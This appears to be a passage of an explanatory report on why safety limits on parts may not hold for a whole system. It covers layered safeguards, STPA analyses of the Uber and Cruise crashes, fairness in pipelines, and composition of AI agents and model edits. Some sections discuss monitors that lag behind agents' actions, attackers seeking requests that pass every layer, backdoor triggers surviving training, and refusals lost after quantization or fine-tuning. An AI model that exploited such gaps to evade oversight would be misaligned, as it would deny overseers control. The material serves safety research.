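| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions, which Dung and Mai attribute to the standard training process all three use. Debate and representation engineering share only one, so on this analysis those two would cover more than the other three together. That assumes developers can combine debate with representation engineering, which Dung and Mai leave open.

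A sixth technique, Scientist AI, would produce a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In theory, it shares no failure conditions with representation engineering. But its main weakness is its cost, and a company that decided not to pay for it would have only representation engineering left.

The table contains judgments, not measured failure rates. Two techniques can be at risk from the same condition and still fail in different cases, and some conditions are surely more likely than others. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may have different weaknesses. They do cite an experiment in which three standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model. Their argument is strongest as advice about what to build next, because a technique that often fails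 can be worth more than a reliable one if it works where the others don't.

Other engineers design for this deliberately. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a safety system for the ATLAS detector at CERN that can shut down equipment independently of its normal control system. But safeguards with separate hardware can still share an assumption. When an electrical fault damaged CERN's main accelerator in 2008, helium escaped much faster than in the worst case considered by an earlier risk analysis. Any safeguards sized for that worst case would have been too small, however different their hardware. Similarly, a pharmacist who read only the software's 30-day list would not have protected any of the 50 patients.

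### How layers make flaws look acceptable

Layers can also hide each other's flaws from the teams responsible for fixing them. If a monitor catches nearly everything that a filter misses, users see little harm and the filter's team has no obvious reason to improve it. The team may notice the weakness only when the monitor fails. To find it earlier, they have to count everything that gets past the filter, including what the monitor catches.

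The other layers also give each team a reason to tolerate a weakness in its own. Suppose the company with three layers wants at most 0.5% of harmful requests to get through. Each team considers loosening its layer to block fewer legitimate requests, which would raise that layer's miss rate from 10% to 20%. Assuming that the other two layers stay at 10% and that misses are independent, each team calculates that the joint rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, well within the limit. Even adding all three teams' increases to the original 0.1% gives only 0.4%.

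But if all three teams make the change, the joint rate is 0.2³, or 0.8%. With a beta factor of 10%, it is about 2.6%. Each team relied on protection that the other two were reducing at the same time.

Under the nuclear regulator's definition, no single layer should be "exclusively relied upon". A team that accepts a poor filter because the monitor is good comes close to breaking that rule. One remedy is to set each layer's pass mark without counting on the other layers. The company would have to accept some of the drawbacks the teams were trying to avoid, such as more blocked requests, but the layers would provide a real margin of safety.

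### Evidence that would support the view

The view would be vindicated if the measured rate at which all layers fail together were close to the separate failure rates multiplied together. To test the three-layer product, a team could send 3,000 harmful requests through the whole system. It should expect about 3 to get past every layer if the misses are independent and about 32 if the beta factor is 10%, so the test would easily distinguish the two cases.

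The team would also need each layer's miss rate on the same requests, including those that another layer had already stopped. An output filter has nothing harmful to inspect when the model refuses, so the team could test the filter on outputs from a version of the model without refusal training.

Very small joint failure rates are impractical to test directly. To be 95% confident that ten layers fail together less than once in ten billion cases, a team would need about 30 billion tests without a joint failure. Any estimate that low therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

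The test requests also have to resemble those the system will face. Ordinary harmful requests may get past different layers at different times, much like the randomly moving holes in the Swiss cheese model. But an attacker searches for a request that gets past every layer, and can then reuse it. Joint rates close to the product would be much stronger evidence if the tests included attackers who knew about every layer and had many attempts, as well as the kinds of failure seen in experiments and in the evaluation incidents of 2026.

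## The case for analysing interactions instead of parts

A third school of thought holds that harm in a complex system often comes from how its parts interact. For example, a traffic jam can form among cars that all work perfectly, so inspecting the cars would not explain it. Supporters of this view therefore think it is a mistake to start with each component's failures, as an error budget does, or with what each safeguard misses, as defence in depth does.

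### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic version of this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Perrow thought accidents were bound to happen in any system that is both tightly coupled and interactively complex. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly reaches the next, leaving little time to step in. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily follow. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators.

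In Perrow's theory, reorganising doesn't solve the problem. Letting local staff make their own decisions loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while central control reduces complexity but tightens the coupling. Perrow regarded such accidents as normal because a large organisation can't reduce complexity and coupling at the same time.

Other researchers pointed to organisations that run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations set goals and safety priorities centrally but let operators make many decisions themselves. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, add that even an inevitable accident may not happen while the system is in use. They also say that a safe period can end after staff gradually depart from written procedures to save effort. Nothing goes wrong until an unusual event requires everyone to act as the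 procedures assumed.

### Accidents in which every part works

Perrow's two properties can help us find likely trouble but not decide what to change. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson offers more practical help. She treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from the interactions among a system's technical, human and organisational parts. In her view, an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, as in the hospital example.

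Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process to keep it within safe limits and receives feedback about its state. An accident happens when the controls fail to keep the system within those limits, whether or not any part has broken. For example, a controller may follow its rules but issue a dangerous command because its information is out of date. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the model to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

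Machine learning adds its own interactions. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google gave the rule "changing anything changes everything". The weight a trained model gives to one input depends on the other inputs, so adding or removing one can shift all the weights when the team retrains the model. The rule also covers training settings and the choice of data. Suppose one model's delivery estimates are 10 minutes too short, and a second model has learned to add 10 minutes to them. If a team corrects only the first model, customers will get estimates that are 10 minutes too long. The rule is an exaggeration, because many changes have no noticeable effect, but it is a good reason not to assume that improving one part will improve the whole.

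Little evidence also connects tests of components to harm. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures of ethical AI and found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures had an explicit criterion for judging the result, and few of those came with a discussion of where to set the threshold. The measures may still be useful, since a count of offensive outputs, for example, can reveal a hazard. But anyone who sets a pass mark for a component assumes some relationship between its score and the harm people suffer, and this literature had not established one.

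### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

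| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
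| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from how objects of the new class typically move. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane, it normally predicted that she would continue along that lane. For more than four seconds, while the car covered over 80 metres, the software never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

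The software also made no specific provision for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here. Without that provision, discarding the history mattered more. The NTSB gives no engineering reason for either choice, though it does for the others.

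The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or find another path, and the operator could take over, but she received no alert.

After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Going from no braking to the maximum took at least 1.4 seconds, so removing the delay alone would not have stopped the car in time, though it could have made the impact less severe. As it was, the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned only a gradual slowdown.

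The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the Volvo's brake module could not prioritize competing commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on a priority rule.

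That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. She had spent 34% of her time in the moving car that evening looking down towards the phone. Until about five months earlier, Uber had put a second person in each car to record unusual events. The company removed that person after a tablet made recording easier, and could then run more test cars. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras.

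### STPA, applied to the crash

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such combinations before an accident. An STPA of Uber's test programme might have gone as follows.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a person on the road. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. One hazard is that the car is on course to hit someone and neither slows nor turns in time. Another is that nobody is watching the road while the car depends on a human to avoid a collision. The operator had created that second hazard about 23 minutes before the crash, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. An analyst who counted only collisions would have missed it, because the car hit nothing that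 time.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they receive. Uber's driving software controlled the brakes and steering and got feedback from the sensors. The operator could override the software, and her feedback came from occasional alerts and her own view of the road. Uber's managers controlled staffing and the software's design, and could see what operators were doing from the camera recordings. The Volvo's automatic braking also belongs in the diagram, with a note that it was disconnected whenever Uber's system was driving.

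The analysts then ask how each controller could act unsafely. It might fail to take a necessary action, take an action when doing so is dangerous, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. They write causal scenarios explaining how each unsafe control action could happen. The table gives some for this crash.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Causal scenario |
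|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Does not slow down as a person walks towards the car's lane | Her classification keeps changing, so the software discards the positions that reveal her direction |
| Driving software | Brakes too late in an emergency | It waits one second in case of a false alarm or a takeover by the operator |
| Driving software | Alerts the operator too late | The alert comes only after the delay |
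| Operator | Does not brake when the software fails to | The car usually drives well, she is looking at her phone, and she gets no alert |
| Uber's managers | Switch off the Volvo's braking without fully replacing it | The two systems interfere, and the managers count on the operator instead |
| Uber's managers | Remove the second person without stronger supervision | The tablet makes recording easier, and supervisors rarely review the video |

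Reading the rows together shows a gap that separate tests could miss. The software withheld braking for a second partly so that the operator could take over, but it did not alert her to the delay. A test of the delay would count the false alarms it prevented, and a test of the operator might measure how quickly she responded to an alert. Both tests could give good results even though neither the software nor the operator would be braking during that second.

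The last task is to turn the scenarios into requirements. One is that the software must alert the operator as soon as it withholds braking. In Tempe, that alert would have come too late. The NTSB calculated that a driver had to begin full braking about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The software must therefore also keep an object's position history when its classification changes, a requirement that an engineer working only on the braking delay would have had no reason to add.

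### The 2023 Cruise accident

The second accident comes closer to Leveson's case of harm without a component failure. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using reports that Cruise commissioned.

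The taxi's software had tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software did not consider possible collisions between other road users. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. If the taxi had braked immediately, it would not have hit her, but it sped up slightly, and the software sent a braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact.

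The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its laser sensors had a poor view of the area closest to the car, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, by which time the taxi was already moving. The sequence was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

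The software could have moved the taxi as far as 100 feet, but a second wrong diagnosis limited the harm from the first. According to Luu's notes on the report by Cruise's lawyers, one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, and the taxi stopped early because the software misdiagnosed the difference in wheel speeds as a sensor fault.

Pulling over is usually sensible, because a stopped taxi blocks traffic. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded cars, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. But pulling over is dangerous when someone may be under the car. An STPA would list it as an unsafe control action in that situation, even if the steering and motor worked perfectly.

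The technical report that Cruise commissioned found no hardware or software failure. Koopman doesn't accept this as an excuse, because the design could not handle a situation that an alert human driver would have stopped to investigate. He also advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. Still, if the finding is right, it supports Leveson's claim, because this taxi would have passed a check for broken parts even after it had dragged someone along the road.

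### Is the chain only visible in hindsight?

Almost any accident looks like a chain of events once investigators list everything that came before it. A sceptic could say that we don't need a theory of interactions to explain the Tempe crash, because some of the flaws were plainly unacceptable on their own.

The NTSB's conclusions partly support the sceptic. The agency gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. Uber prohibited phone use while driving and could dismiss operators for it, so no gate had approved this flaw. The NTSB also found that Uber should have expected people to cross away from crosswalks. The company trained its operators for such encounters, they reported having them, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber's test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, so several design choices may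 never have been properly checked for safety. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". By a strict definition, in which every flaw passes its own gate, Tempe is only partly a compound failure.

The investigators judged some of the choices in combination. They accepted that pausing before an emergency manoeuvre might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are likely. But they were concerned that Uber had combined the pause with a rule against braking merely to make a collision less severe. They also concluded that the effect of removing one layer of protection depends on the layers that remain. Removing the second person from the car was "even more significant" because technical choices had already weakened the other protections.

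Another way to test the chain is to change one link at a time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Volvo simulated the crash with its automatic braking on, varying the pedestrian's movement across 20 runs. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

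Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. So correcting any one of several flaws would probably have prevented the death or made it less likely. Even the phone, the hardest flaw to defend, might have caused no harm that night if the Volvo's brakes had been active. This is the best reply to the sceptic, because it shows that a flaw can be unacceptable in itself and still hurt no one unless other flaws are present.

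Hindsight is a more serious problem for the STPA table above. Anyone who knows how the crash happened can choose the right rows. An analyst in 2017 would have written many more rows, most of them about events that never occurred, and might not have prioritised the ones shown here. But an analyst with only a description of the design could have asked who brakes during the one-second delay. A fair test of STPA would be to give analysts the documents from before an accident, then count how many of the accident's causes they found and how many false leads they produced.

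### Applications to frontier AI

Recent studies of frontier AI avoid hindsight because they analyse accidents that have not happened. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Barrett and colleagues provide prompts that help analysts ask how AI could cause a loss of control at each part of a control loop, from the controller's rules to its sensors and delays. They stress that an AI system could operate exactly as its trainers intended and still create a hazard. They cover one simple kind of control loop and leave systems with several AI agents for later work.

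In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply STPA and two related methods to a more demanding case, a hypothetical but typical AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own code and infrastructure. They assume the company has safeguards such as sandboxes, automated monitoring and human review of code.

One of those methods looks for gaps in a written description of who controls what. Applied to AI companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws, it produced about 50 findings. The documents named no person or group responsible for four important tasks, including reporting incidents and deciding when to pause or restrict a system. They named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could shrink it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have assigned these tasks internally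 without saying so in public.

The documents describe controls that enforce rules about what an agent may access or run, but not who writes those rules. Human reviewers check each code change separately, and nobody has the stated job of watching how the rules and changes add up over time. A hundred small exceptions could each pass review and together steadily weaken the company's protection.

The researchers' STPA found that delays can make an otherwise sound control useless. Their model includes monitoring that may lag 30 minutes behind an agent's actions. An agent that acted every 10 seconds would take 180 actions in that time, so by the time a monitor correctly identified a harmful change, the agent could have built many others on top of it. The third method, which examines ordinary variation in how people work, indicated that routine adjustments can gradually make safeguards less independent.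 A company might then keep all its original safeguards but get less protection from them.

All of these are possible problems in an imaginary company. They show what to ask a real company, which could repeat the analysis with its internal data, but they are not evidence of how often the problems occur.

### Scenarios without probabilities

A common complaint about STPA is that its list of scenarios doesn't show which one to address first. A company that accepts harm in at most 1% of uses also can't tell from the list whether its system meets that limit.

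Carlucci and colleagues say they did not estimate probabilities for loss of control because there is no agreed list of steps leading to it and there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Tests of whether models tend to behave dangerously are still too immature to make up for this, so a precise figure would mostly reflect the analyst's guesses. Analysts can estimate probabilities for some cyberattacks because they have a standard catalogue of attackers' steps and decades of data.

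The scenarios depend on judgment too. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that another team could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. In their view, the method is valuable because it makes such judgments open to checking. That is an advantage over an expert's unexplained opinion, but STPA, like fault trees, cannot guarantee that the analysts have thought of everything.

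A team can, however, use STPA to work out what to measure. Uber's design treated the operator as the main protection in an emergency, and an analyst who questioned this could have used the company's own videos to check how often operators watched the road. On the night of the crash, the operator watched it about two-thirds of the time, so the main protection was missing for the other third. An error budget could have included that figure once someone had identified inattention as a failure to count. In the inequality for component budgets, STPA can move harm from the unlisted term into the listed ones, but it can't show that the unlisted term is zero.

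## Do limits on the parts carry over to the whole?

Under US federal guidelines on hiring, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose an employer uses one program to decide whom to interview and another to decide whom to hire. From 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, the first program picks 400 from group A and 340 from group B, a ratio of 0.85. The second picks 20% of A's interviewees and 17% of B's, which is 0.85 again. Each program passes the four-fifths test, but the employer hires 80 people from group A and about 58 from group B. The ratio for the whole process is

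0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

which fails. Five stages at 0.85 would bring it down to 0.44. The guidelines apply the test to the total selection process first, so an employer who follows them should notice the problem. A supplier that tests only its own program will not.

Because the ratios multiply, the employer can guarantee 0.8 overall by requiring at least 0.895 at each of two stages, or 0.957 at each of five. Limits on the parts carry over here if someone sets them based on the overall target.

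### Stages that judge different things

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, derive the same rule for equal opportunity, a standard under which qualified people in every group have the same chance of selection. A qualified applicant's chance of getting the job is

P(hired) = P(interviewed) × P(hired, if interviewed)

so the ratio between two groups is again the product of the ratios at each stage. One stage can therefore undo another's correction. In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. Making minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview raises their expected number of hires from 0.2 to 0.5. If the hiring stage is then only a third as likely to choose them, the number falls back to 0.2.

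The rule works only if both stages measure fairness among the same people, those qualified for the job. Bower and colleagues point out that the interview stage may select on something else, such as the quality of a CV. Suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job, but only 50 in group B have a good CV, compared with 80 in group A, because fewer of them had help writing one. The first program selects everyone with a good CV for an interview, and the second selects half of the qualified interviewees to hire. Each program treats the groups identically by its own standard, so both ratios are 1. But the employer hires 40 qualified people from group A and 25 from group B, a ratio of 0.625.

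### Fairness between individuals

Other researchers compare individuals instead of groups. Let D(u, v) be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for a decision. A classifier is individually fair if, for every pair,

|P(u is selected) − P(v is selected)| ≤ D(u, v)

One fairness rule requires a classifier to give equally qualified people equal chances and similar people similar chances. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that a system can break this rule even when each of its classifiers follows it.

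One example is college admissions. Suppose two students differ by 0.1 in qualifications, and every college admits the stronger one with probability 0.2 and the weaker one with probability 0.1. Each college is fair in the sense that its admission probabilities differ by no more than the students do. If both students apply to five colleges that decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 67% and 41%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 26. With twenty colleges it shrinks to 11, because both students are now likely to get an offer somewhere.

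Dwork and Ilvento also give a condition that prevents this. If a set of colleges is fair as a whole and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of an offer, adding another fair college that also gives everyone at least a 50% chance keeps the whole set fair. The new gap is at most half the old gap plus half the new college's gap, so it can't exceed the limit that applies to both.

Fair decisions can also produce an unfair result when they compete. Suppose a website has space for one advertisement, and a jobs advertiser bids for two equally qualified people with probability 0.8 each. A household goods advertiser bids for the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.6, which is fair because the two people differ in how likely they are to buy. If the household goods advertiser wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement 72% of the time and the second only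 32%. Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair classifiers can produce this kind of result whatever rule decides who wins when both bid. They restore fairness by choosing an advertiser at random, without using any information about the person, and then using only that advertiser's classifier, but the site then shows fewer advertisements.

Whether a combination is fair can also depend on the definition of fairness. In another of their examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half has 50%, so both groups average 75%. After two independent applications, 93.75% of group B but only 87.5% of group A have been accepted at least once. A gap has opened between the groups, even though the gap between any two individuals has stayed the same or shrunk.

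### Unfairness from two perfectly fair stages

In the cases so far, the later stage treats a person the same way regardless of who else is present. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study processes in which one stage selects a group and the next scores each member, possibly taking the other members into account.

In their shortest counterexample, a company divides all candidates into fixed teams and hires one team at random, so everyone has the same chance of a job. It then promotes the whole team if it hired team 1, and nobody if it hired any other team. Members of the same team always get the same treatment. But if two identical candidates are in teams 1 and 2, the first is certain to be promoted if hired, while the second has no chance of promotion.

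This gap is the largest possible, and tighter limits on each stage would not reduce it. The gap between individuals is already zero at both stages, so a budget that added the two gaps would predict no unfairness.

The company's rule in that example is absurd, but ordinary pay policies can have similar effects. Dwork and colleagues compare two teams of five under two bonus schemes. The table shows four of the ten people.

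| Person | Team | Qualification | Share of a fixed team bonus of 100 | Bonus based on team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.8 | 35 | 60 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.7 | 25 | 60 |
| Frank | 2 | 0.8 | 57 | 40 |
| George | 2 | 0.6 | 36 | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Frank gets far more from the fixed bonus because his teammates are weaker. George even gets more than Bob, although Bob is better qualified. Under the second scheme, being on the weaker team is a disadvantage instead.

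A stage-by-stage audit misses this because neither auditor makes the necessary comparison. The hiring auditor checks each candidate's chance of a job and has no bonuses to examine. The pay auditor compares only people on the same team, and Alice and Frank are never on the same team. Well-intentioned team assignments can make matters worse. If a company puts talented minority employees on the same team so they can support one another, they also have to compete with one another for promotion, while talented majority employees stand out on other teams.

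An audit of the whole process would catch the unfairness, but Dwork and colleagues note that it wouldn't show either department what to change, and the company would need a new audit whenever its pay policy changed. They prefer to design the first stage so that it remains fair under a range of later policies. This requires similar people to have similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. Two teams are of the same kind if the later policies would treat those people alike in either.

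If the later stage ignores teammates, any fair hiring method satisfies this condition. If swapping one team member for a similar person hardly changes the scores, the company needs a hiring method that never favours the less likely candidate for a particular place on a team. That ensures fairness across all applicants, but fairness among those hired requires a stricter method. If scores depend only on how many people of each quality level a team has, the company can fix those numbers in suitable proportions and choose fairly within each level. The hiring department needs to know what kind of policy will follow, but not its details. This is much like an assume-guarantee contract, so the two departments can't set their fairness limits completely independently.

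### Proofs about safety

Safety can fail to carry over in an even simpler way. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an AI agent as a set of capabilities, with rules for which capabilities produce others. Suppose one agent has capability 1, another has capability 2, and the two capabilities together produce a forbidden one. Each agent is safe alone because it cannot reach the forbidden capability, but the pair is unsafe because together they can.

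Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is minimal and that security researchers have long known of similar cases. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. The necessary structure is therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often it leads to harm. Spera works for the AI company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's checking method.

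*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a list of approved agents cannot always allow every safe combination and exclude every dangerous one. Suppose there are two agents of one type, α₁ and α₂, and two of another, β₁ and β₂. α₁ is dangerous with β₁, and α₂ with β₂, as if each pair held two halves of the same key, but the mixed pairs are safe. A list that allows both safe pairs must include all four agents, so it also allows the dangerous pairs. A regulator could still make a safe list by approving only α₁ and β₂, but this would reject agents that are harmless in other combinations.

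Real systems often have weaknesses where their parts connect. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) models eight combinations of the protocols that agents use to connect to tools and to one another. Of 43 security requirements for the combined systems, 30 had counterexamples. In some cases, two protocols had different rules for consent, and the software connecting them resolved the difference silently. The researchers chose requirements that test the boundaries between protocols, so the 70% failure rate doesn't apply to agent systems in general.

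Some theorems show that limits on the parts do carry over to the whole. *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (2026) covers systems of simple machines that exchange messages. If two such systems connect through suitable gateways, the combined system keeps their safety properties. For most of these properties, this requires that no machine is ever in a state where it could either send or receive. An engineer can check this for a small protocol, but nobody has a comparable condition for the billions of numbers inside a language model.

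### Combining edits, unlearning and compression

For language models, researchers therefore rely on experiments. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a trained model. Knowledge editing corrects particular facts, unlearning removes hazardous knowledge, and compression reduces the computing resources needed to run the model. They tried three methods of editing, three of unlearning and four of compression, mostly on Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

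They applied each pair of changes in both orders and reported two measures. Order-free error is the shortfall from a perfect score in the better order, and order sensitivity is the difference between the scores in the two orders. The table converts these measures back into scores for one group of tests, where the score is the share of edits that worked in a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. This compression, called quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely, and AWQ and GPTQ are two common methods.

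| Editing method | Quantization method | Edit success, better order | Edit success, worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | AWQ | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | GPTQ | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | AWQ | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | GPTQ | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| MEMIT, which rewrites selected parameters | AWQ | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| MEMIT, which rewrites selected parameters | GPTQ | 0.84 | 0.81 |

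A team that chose its editing and compression methods separately could get a result anywhere from 0.21 to 1.00. A general test would not reveal this difference. On MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, all six pairs of methods scored 0.58 or 0.59 in the better order.

No single order suited every method. Editing worked better before GPTQ but after AWQ, and usually after pruning, which sets some of a model's parameters to zero. Unlearning generally worked better before compression. Some combinations barely interfered, such as editing and an unlearning method called RMU. With fine-tuning as the editing method, edit success was at least 0.99 in either order. With another unlearning method, gradient difference, it was 0.99 in one order and 0.32 in the other. Tests on two other models of similar size showed mostly the same trends, except for editing combined with compression.

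Later work found similar interference with unlearning. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that compression can damage forgetting more than it damages general usefulness, and they propose a training method that reduces the problem. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), the size of the effect depends on what the model is supposed to forget. Removing particular texts was much less stable than removing hazardous knowledge.

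### Whether refusals survive compression

A company that releases a compressed model may test safety before compression and only quality afterwards. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined this shortcut in 51 combinations of model and compression format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 percentage points, while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ. The worst was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model compressed with GPTQ, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68.

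These are compound failures because the original model passed a safety test and the compression passed a quality test. But three milder formats, which keep more bits per parameter, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points. AI systems judged all the answers, though a second judge didn't change any of the nine verdicts.

Models represent refusal partly as a direction in their internal activity, but preserving this direction does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing. In every quantized model that Kadadekar probed, the direction was almost unchanged, with a similarity above 0.97, yet some of those models had lost most of their refusals. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also found that quantization mostly preserves the direction, while pruning often shifts it, but its conclusion that quantized models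 keep the original's safety does not hold for all the models Kadadekar probed.

Even when a model's overall refusal rate is stable, the requests it refuses can change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested the effect of compressing the working memory that a model builds up as it reads and writes. With 4-bit compression, Mixtral-8x7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests rose from 37.5% to 38.4%. But the model now answered 19 of the 120 requests it had originally refused, and refused 22 it had originally answered. A check on the average refusal rate would miss the 19 newly answered harmful requests.

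Some of those changes may not be specific to compression. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that safety results also vary between random runs, and that earlier audits did not compare quantization with other disturbances of the same size. Those audits disagree on whether compression raises or lowers safety, and their results depend on the model and method. For a team deciding what to test, the cause matters less than the possibility that a result from before compression no longer holds.

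### Fine-tuning and merging

Further training can also undo an earlier safety result, even when the new data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on school mathematics problems made two models substantially less safe, though not by as much as training on harmful data did. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that the size of such safety losses is uncertain. Researchers usually run each experiment only once because of the cost, and they disagree on basic questions such as whether longer training makes the loss worse.

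More thorough tests before the update would not fully solve this. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee its behaviour after an update. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still have different parameters. Training acts on the parameters, so the same small update may leave one model safe and make the other harmful. Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave this way, so their experiments show that the failure is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens by accident.

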